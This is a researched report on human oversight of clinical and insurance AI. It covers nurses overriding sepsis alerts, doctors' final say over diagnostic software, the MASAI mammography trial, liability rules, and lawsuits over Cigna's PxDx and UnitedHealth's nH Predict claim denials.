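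About 500 nurses at Barker's facility have filed a grievance, a formal complaint under their union contract, arguing that HCA does not sufficiently honour their preferences. The grievance will probably go to an arbitrator, who could issue a binding decision, but only long after the shifts in question. In the meantime, nurses on the floor are accountable to their patients.

### One sepsis alert, from the model to the record

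Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients have a better chance if treatment starts early. Hospitals therefore use models that estimate a patient's risk and display a warning. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of one such warning in Henderson, Nevada, as the nurse Adam Hart remembers it:

1. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis.
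2. The charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, followed the protocol. She or he told Hart to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.
3. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not coping, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused.
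4. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart objected to the fluids, which the protocol prescribed for anyone with that alert, regardless of kidney function. He could object without disagreeing with the model, and the woman may well have had sepsis. A more accurate model would not have helped. The charge nurse may have shown automation bias, which also affects doctors' diagnoses, but may equally have been following a hospital rule that allowed no exceptions.

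Hart used clinical judgement to predict what would happen to this patient, while the hospital's protocol set out what staff should do for a typical patient when nobody has time to think. That lack of time is a good reason to have a protocol in an emergency department, but the protocol becomes dangerous when a colleague treats a nurse's reason for departing from it as disobedience.

Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but the charge nurse could have asked someone else to hang them, and only the physician could prescribe dopamine. The physician had final authority, but used it only because he or she happened to be within earshot. A hospital could avoid relying on luck by pausing the protocol whenever a nurse objects and calling in a physician within a few minutes.

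The model works mostly from the patient's electronic record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out that much of what clinicians notice is not in it, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Afterwards, the record would show an alert followed by an hour without fluids. Unless someone also writes down the catheter and the reason for the dopamine, an auditor who checks only how fast staff gave fluids will count Hart's decision as a failure. The patient would probably never learn that software had prompted the argument.

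### When an override costs something

Hart's hospital would not comment on the case, but said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That description fits the alert better than it fits the instruction that followed. A nurse can still have to spend time responding to a system even when she is free to reject its conclusion.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with care teams. Mitchell can decide that an alert is wrong, but under the policy he cannot treat it as less urgent than the patient in front of him.

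Penalties can be informal, or only feared. Sonoma Valley Sun's *Kaiser Nurses Say Technology Is Making Their Jobs — and Patient Care — Worse* (2026) describes a nurse on Kaiser's telephone advice line who spoke to an elderly woman newly diagnosed with terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but cut the call short because she feared a lower monthly score and a reprimand for going off script. Kaiser denies that it uses average call length to assess staff, and says that people review the output of its tools. If that is true, the nurse gave up her judgement to avoid a penalty that did not exist. That is still a failure of oversight, because nobody had convinced her that she could safely use her discretion.

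### What the nurse surveys can show

Black Book, a commercial research firm, asked 202 nurses about such pressures in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The other answers suggest why:

- 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions
- 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff
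- 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context
- 51% said their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching

Some nurses adapt in ways that make the records less reliable. In the same survey, 52% had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third were less willing to report a near miss. Managers who see few overrides on a dashboard may therefore think the system works well even though nurses have stopped challenging it.

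Even if the survey's 202 nurses were a random sample, the 38% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. TechTarget does not explain how Black Book chose them, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The remaining 62% may include nurses who are unsure or have never had to override anything, as well as those who expect punishment. The survey also measured what nurses feel and report, not how often hospitals discipline them.

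National Nurses United ran a much larger survey, but only of its own members. More than 2,300 nurses responded between January and March 2024. Sixty per cent disagreed with one item, which Firth quotes in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*: "I trust my employer will implement AI with patient safety as the first priority." A nurse could think her employer is careful but still disagree because she doubts that it puts safety before money.

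Half the nurses surveyed said their employers used electronic records to calculate patient acuity, meaning how sick a patient is and how much nursing they need (Advisory Board, 2024). Of these nurses, 69% said the computer's assessment differed from their own. The calculation depends on nurses entering information in real time. When they fall behind with charting on the busiest shifts, their patients may look less sick than they are, and the unit may get too few staff. The survey cannot show how often the two assessments differed, or which was right when they did.

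The union is not a neutral pollster. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, although it does not reject the technology outright. Black Book, which does not share that position, also found widespread distrust, so it is less likely that the union simply produced the result it wanted. Neither survey justifies a claim about what most American nurses experience.

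### A part in choosing the tools

Several hospitals involve nurses before an alert reaches the ward. At Mount Sinai in New York, any staff member can propose an AI tool. A wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and she now trains her colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, a former nurse who runs the hospital's digital programme, says many of those colleagues have adopted it. Stanford's chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, recruited doctors but no nurses to his team until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises colleagues to ask nurses first and to believe the nurse if a doctor disagrees.

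Nurses at UC Davis Health in California questioned the BioButton after the hospital had chosen it. The sensor, worn on the chest, tracked temperature, heart rate and breathing in patients on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a right in the union's contract to demand a formal discussion before the launch. She asked, among other things, how quickly nurses would have to respond to alerts, and says managers had few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. The hospital says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

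The hospital seems to have run the pilot properly, since it compared the device with what it already had and was willing to stop. But nurses who help choose tools still need the power to override them, because the bedsore model can be wrong about a patient even when the nurse helped design it. Mount Sinai's nurses also disagree about how much time the technology saves. Its heart clinic credits Sofiya, an AI agent that telephones patients before a procedure, with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, while the nurse Denash Forbes told the city council that nurses still have to check its work.

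### What the New York contracts let nurses do

About 15,000 New York nurses went on strike on 12 January 2026, partly over AI. About 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, approved three-year contracts on 11 February. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian approved theirs after 41 days on strike. Fortune (2026) includes "artificial intelligence protections" in the union's list of gains at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, and HealthDay, also relying on the union's account, describes them as limits on how hospitals can use AI in care. Neither summary quotes the clauses or states whether a nurse may disregard an alert without giving a reason.

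Marilyn Shuler, who worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, writes in the Bronx Times article *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients* that the union negotiated language to protect patient care and stop AI or unproven technology from replacing nurses. She and 11 colleagues reviewed patients' records and argued with insurers over refused payments. When they returned from the strike, they had to use software from Datavant. In July the hospital laid off all 12, effective 1 September. Shuler says two doctors and the software took over their work.

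Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reports that Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, called this a violation of the contract. Montefiore denies that it replaced the nurses with Datavant and calls the software a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). The "nonclinical" label could matter because, if the clauses restrict AI only in patient care, the hospital can say that they do not apply to letters to insurers. The nurses can answer that deciding which refusals to fight takes clinical judgement and affects whether patients get treatment.

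So far the contract has given the nurses grounds to accuse the hospital of a breach, but it did not keep them in their jobs during the dispute. A right to block the change until an arbitrator ruled would have helped them more, though hospitals would resist it because a dispute could delay useful software for months.

HCA's nurses now have a chance to negotiate more precise terms. Their union is starting contract talks at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents staff, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). The union is demanding that HCA stop using Timpani. If HCA refuses, the nurses could ask for a named person in each hospital who can change any shift, and a deadline for that person to reply.

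## Doctors who use AI to diagnose, and whether their final say improves the decision

Health authorities want doctors to have the final say when AI helps make a diagnosis, just as the physician who ordered dopamine for Adam Hart's patient could overrule the charge nurse and the protocol. Experiments show that doctors sometimes correct the software but also sometimes replace its correct answer with a wrong one, although health authorities usually assume that a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

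### The rule that the clinician decides

The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health in June 2021. The first is to protect human autonomy, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). The technology website ICTworks quotes WHO as saying this means that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Like the European social partners a year earlier, WHO referred to "humans" without naming a profession.

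*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications and found that most of the 168 passages it analysed did not specify who was in control. It counted 25 mentions of clinicians in that role, five of patients and four of designers.

In Italy, Article 7 of Law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025) allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to those who practise medicine. FNOMCeO (2025), the federation of Italy's medical associations, explains the clause in almost the same words. Article 10 sets up a national AI platform that will offer "non-binding" suggestions to doctors and other health professionals.

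Article 7 also gives patients a right to know that AI is in use, but not whether the doctor agreed with it. It requires AI systems to be reliable and periodically checked and updated. It does not specify which doctor decides when several treat the same patient, how much time that doctor needs, or what happens if the doctor approves every output without reading it. By contrast, Italy's new employment decree makes a dismissal void if no person really decided on it, though this remedy could not undo the harm of a missed cancer.

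### What the rule is for

The most obvious purpose of giving a doctor the final say is safety. She can examine the patient, ask about symptoms and notice things that nobody entered in the record, so she can catch some of the software's mistakes.

The rule also identifies who answers for the decision. Hille and colleagues found this purpose of human control in 22 passages, and mentions of compliance with ethical or legal norms in 23. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, has a framework for using AI that relies on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off the output, according to Medical Brief.

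Patients' trust is another reason. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* describes workshops in which people with Parkinson's disease strongly preferred AI that health professionals oversee. One said many people would find it "very scary" to know that a machine had made decisions about their health.

A doctor's signature on an AI-assisted diagnosis can reassure the patient and identify someone to blame, even if the doctor contributed nothing to the decision. The patient is safer only if the doctor's review prevents more harm than it causes.

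### When a doctor's review reduces errors

Consider a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The software is wrong at a rate *e*. The doctor catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. The final error rate is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term is the software's errors that she fails to catch, and the right-hand term is the errors that she introduces.

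Suppose the software misdiagnoses 5% of patients and the doctor corrects 40% of its errors. Among 10,000 patients, the software makes 500 mistakes and she corrects 200. If she also overrides 1% of its 9,500 correct answers, she adds 95 mistakes, and the final error rate is 3.95%. If she overrides 3%, she adds 285 mistakes and the rate rises to 5.85%, which is worse than accepting every answer. She breaks even at 200 wrong overrides, or about 2.1% of the software's correct answers.

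The doctor's final say therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. This gets harder as the software improves. If she catches 40% of the software's errors, she would have to override fewer than 10% of its correct answers when it is wrong one time in five, and fewer than about 0.4% when it is wrong one time in a hundred.

The formula counts all errors equally, which doctors would not. If the 200 mistakes she corrected were missed cancers and the 285 she added were needless biopsies, most patients would be glad of her review. The formula also compares the doctor's error rate when using the software to the error rate of the software alone. If she would have misdiagnosed 8% of the patients without the software, their combined error rate of 5.85% is still an improvement on her own work.

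### What doctors do when they see the AI's answer

In a well-known 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at all levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

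These figures provide rough values for *d* and *f*. The very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions but departed from 18% of the correct ones, so their review would reduce errors only if the software was wrong more than 28% of the time. In practice they would probably do better, because the experiment counted any departure from the right category as an error, even if it would not have changed the patient's care. The experiment also used fictitious software, and its planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

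Doctors can also be too sceptical. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. Telling them to be more critical of AI could therefore raise *f* as well as *d*.

Training alone does not keep doctors from being misled by AI errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with ChatGPT recommendations to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done worse without the training.

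*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, for example, 50 US doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Current models are much stronger, so doctors may have even less room to improve on their answers to such cases. But whoever wrote the cases had already selected and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

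The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. The formula implies this result, since more accurate software leaves fewer errors for people to correct and more correct answers for them to wrongly overrule.

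Results from breast screening are more encouraging. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. With AI support, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.01, and did not call back significantly more or fewer women for further tests. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference may come from which cases they chose.

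PRAIM also used a design that may reduce automation bias. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning so that the radiologist would look again. The radiologist had therefore already formed an opinion before seeing the warning.

### What the AI and the radiologists decided in MASAI

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, and the final analyses cover 105,915 women.

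The AI gave every examination a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

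The radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests. The AI could not recall a woman or clear her by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. But the trial's registered plan made recall the default for the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
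|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | (comparison) |

An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly cleared. The 29% rise in detection was statistically significant. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had narrowly missed significance, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women against 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

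The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse, and it did. That uncertainty leaves some doubt about whether all the extra cancers found at screening would have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues against this doubt because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, because it would show that screening had caught tumours that would otherwise have caused symptoms within a year or two.

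MASAI shows that radiologists with this software did at least as well as two radiologists without it, for much less work. No group of women had the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists' final say improved on the software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this by having two radiologists and an AI system read each examination and comparing different combinations of them. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Even in this study, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the women whose examinations the AI flagged.

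In MASAI, the people who set the threshold decided that one radiologist was enough for every woman with a score below 10, and nobody made that decision case by case. A software update can also change who gets a second reader. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so most women who later developed one would have had a single reader.

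A programme like MASAI would presumably comply with Italy's Law 132, since a doctor still decides about each woman. But the right to know that AI is in use would be more useful if it also covered whether one or two doctors read the scan.

### Who answers for an error

Suppose an AI gives a mammogram a score of 3. Only one radiologist reads it, and she sees no sign of cancer and clears the patient, who turns out to have the disease. The patient may have a claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the AI's manufacturer, and each claim depends on different facts.

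A malpractice claim against the radiologist generally requires proof that her care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that the lapse caused harm. Missing a cancer is not automatically negligent, because careful radiologists also miss some. The AI makes the standard less certain. A doctor might be negligent for trusting an output her colleagues would have doubted, or for ignoring a warning they would have followed.

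The hospital may be liable for its employee's negligence and for its own, such as failing to test the software on its own patients or ignoring reports of errors. In Italy, a 2017 law on medical liability makes it easier for a patient to sue the hospital than an employed doctor. The patient can sue the hospital for breach of contract, while the doctor usually faces only a tort claim, in which the patient has to prove fault. A hospital that has paid compensation can recover money from the doctor only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

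The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective, but this is difficult for a patient to prove without access to the software. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let a court order the company to disclose evidence. In very complex cases, a court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely. In the United States, a manufacturer can often argue that it met its duty by warning the doctor about known risks, which tends to move the dispute back to the doctor.

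WHO's guidance, which the UN's telecommunications agency reissued as ITU (2022), acknowledges that most countries have not settled how to divide responsibility between manufacturers and clinical users. WHO expects hospitals and other institutions to take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. It also suggests a "faultless" model that holds everyone involved in developing and using the system responsible, regardless of their intentions or ability to control the outcome. This would spare patients from having to work out whose mistake it was. But people who pay the same share however carefully they work have less reason to be careful, so the model would still need professional discipline or insurance premiums that depend on conduct.

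### Does the doctor take the blame for a system she cannot check?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" from accidents in aviation and nuclear power. In her account, the operator who takes the blame also protects the technology's reputation. Lawton (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, makes a similar argument about medicine.

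*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that regulators who rely on the clinician's review are shifting responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

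A doctor in this position has good reason to order the biopsy, since patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over a needless test. An experiment with mock jurors suggests that the fear of being sued is realistic. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When an AI system had detected the bleed, 73% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty, compared with 56% when he had used no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the figure was 50%, not significantly lower than without AI. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate, but the result suggests that a doctor's legal risk rises more when she overrides an AI's warning than it falls when she agrees with an AI that found nothing.

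A doctor can have good reason to use an AI system even if she cannot see how it reaches its findings. Sau and Ng (2023) point out in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* that doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because clinical trials support them. They describe software that looks for a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor may be unable to see what the software found in the recording, but she can check the result with an ultrasound, which shows how well the heart pumps. In a trial with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, doctors with the software diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, without ordering significantly more ultrasounds.

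So the doctor can check an output without understanding the software if she has an independent test and time to use it. A positive result will often lead to such a test, but a negative one usually will not, because doctors don't order a scan for every patient the software classifies as healthy. This argument is also weaker in an emergency, as with the sepsis alert in Nevada.

The claim about blame is partly right. The law requires a doctor to take reasonable care, not to guarantee the software's accuracy, and hospitals or insurers usually pay the damages. But she may still face a complaint to her regulator, months of proceedings and harm to her reputation, while the people who chose the software and its threshold may face no questions. The radiologist who cleared the woman with a score of 3 signed the result, but she did not decide that the woman would have only one reader. If a second radiologist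 would probably have seen the tumour, it is fairest to blame the programme that removed the second reading, unless the first radiologist overlooked something obvious.

### Moving responsibility to institutions

The Lancet published a strong version of this criticism on 6 June 2026, in a Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reproduced its summary and two extracts for an international health information network. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", and give three reasons:

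- AI can amplify existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale.
- A single, supposedly neutral reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.
- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the output.

Better training helps least with the problem of a single reviewer. A doctor who sees one older migrant woman with a wrong result cannot tell that the software often fails for women like her. The hospital has to compare results across patients to find that out. Still, the claim that oversight is mostly symbolic seems too broad. The radiologists in the MASAI trial had a real decision to make, and specificity stayed the same even though most examinations had only one reader.

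Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The power to suspend would add the most to what hospitals have now, because a doctor who overrides the software for one patient doesn't stop it from being used on the next. Anyone with that power would need data on the system's errors and would have to consider that suspending a useful system can also harm patients.

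W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also wants regulators to rely less on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the pair to have the strengths of both. The pair can fall short of this even when the doctor is competent.

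Other critics would keep the doctor's review but improve its conditions. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, doctors need knowledge, the power to intervene and time to assess the outputs. Sterz and colleagues also call for the first two. A hospital can provide all three for a radiologist with a planned reading list. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that in many poorer countries clinicians have so many patients that continuous human oversight is unrealistic and may add risk. A clinic with one doctor might do better to reserve her time for doubtful cases. A pilot in Utah goes further and lets software renew some prescriptions without involving a clinician each time.

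Hospitals could also find out whether their doctors' final say improves diagnoses. They would need to record every override and follow the patient until the correct diagnosis is known. They would also have to follow a random sample of patients whose doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis, to learn how many of its errors doctors missed. If most overrides turn out to be wrong, the hospital should find out whether fear of liability, lack of time or poor information caused them before telling doctors to trust the software more.

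## Health insurers and the doctors who sign AI-assisted refusals

An American patient often needs a second doctor to agree that the insurer should pay for a treatment. This doctor works for the insurer and has usually never met the patient. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so insurers can point to a doctor's signature on each refusal. Patients insured by two large companies, Cigna and UnitedHealth, have sued because they believe software made the decisions.

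### From the request to the appeal

Insurers check whether care is medically necessary before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a facility (continued-stay review) or when the bill arrives afterwards (claim review). The steps are similar in each case:

1. The patient's doctor or hospital sends a request or a bill, with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure.
2. Software applies a rule or a model. A rule might list the diagnoses for which the insurer pays for a blood test. A model might predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need.
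3. The insurer approves straightforward cases and puts the rest in a queue, often after a nurse has looked at them.
4. A reviewing doctor, whom insurers call a medical director, approves or refuses payment.
5. The patient receives a notice of the refusal.
6. The patient can appeal to the insurer, to an outside reviewer, or to one after the other.

Formally, the medical director decides at step 4. But if she signs whatever reaches her, the people who wrote the rule for step 2 have in effect made the decision, perhaps years earlier. In that case, nobody may read the file unless the patient appeals, and most patients never do.

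### Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it in 2021. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The news organisation ProPublica investigated the refusal with The Capitol Forum in 2023 and found that the medical director who signed it had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

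Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

As former executives describe it, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), the system behind these refusals, is a simple rule and not AI. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for particular illnesses. The computer picked out claims that did not match, and medical directors refused them in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is even an "algorithm", although a list that a computer checks automatically would ordinarily count as one.

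The list was profitable because it let Cigna skip the review. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small bills instead. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to add it. It had expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review of each claim could have cost.

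Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the patient has already had the test. Van Terheyden had already been tested, but a patient who has had to pay $350 may skip the next test. Cigna argued in court that the suits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

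Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. By that reasoning, nobody's first test could be justified. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had at least considered the records, so a longer review does not guarantee a sensible decision.

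In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients suing Cigna in California say its doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits in spring 2025 but let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). On 30 October 2026, before any trial on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful, patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

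### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict tool

The dispute with UnitedHealth concerns a predictive model, nH Predict. Its developer, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

The model compares a patient with similar ones in a database of about six million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. It estimates how long she will stay in a nursing facility, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. The court calls it an AI program. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, points out that it is not generative AI, but a forecast can influence a decision as easily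 as text from a chatbot.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies that the software was the reason. The plaintiffs make several broader allegations, which the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises:

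- UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover.
- It required employees to follow the model's "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs.
- Patients who appealed a claim refusal won more than 90% of the time, so the company knew that the model was inaccurate.
- When a patient won an appeal, the company immediately sent another refusal.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the model to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment.

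Coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though the company says each coordinator makes the final choice. The model could therefore affect coverage even if the company's account is accurate. Suppose it predicts a 17-day stay for one patient and a 30-day stay for another with the same needs. If their coordinators schedule reviews accordingly, the first patient faces a possible refusal almost two weeks earlier. The medical director would still decide whether to refuse coverage, but the model would have influenced when she had to decide.

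HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents show that naviHealth wanted to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length in 2023, and that employees who missed this target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, coordinators had a strong reason to refer patients for possible refusal when the predicted stay ended, whatever the medical directors did afterwards.

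### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these plans. He allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise. At this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he did not find that they were.

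He also excused the plaintiffs from completing the four levels of Medicare appeals. An independent review organisation looks at the case twice, followed by an administrative judge and then the Medicare Appeals Council. If UnitedHealth did answer each successful appeal with another refusal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end, hardly anyone could have finished the process.

The March *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversees it. UnitedHealth also had to produce records of how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who make recommendations on this care, which could show whether the alleged target existed. The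 company did not have to disclose the source code.

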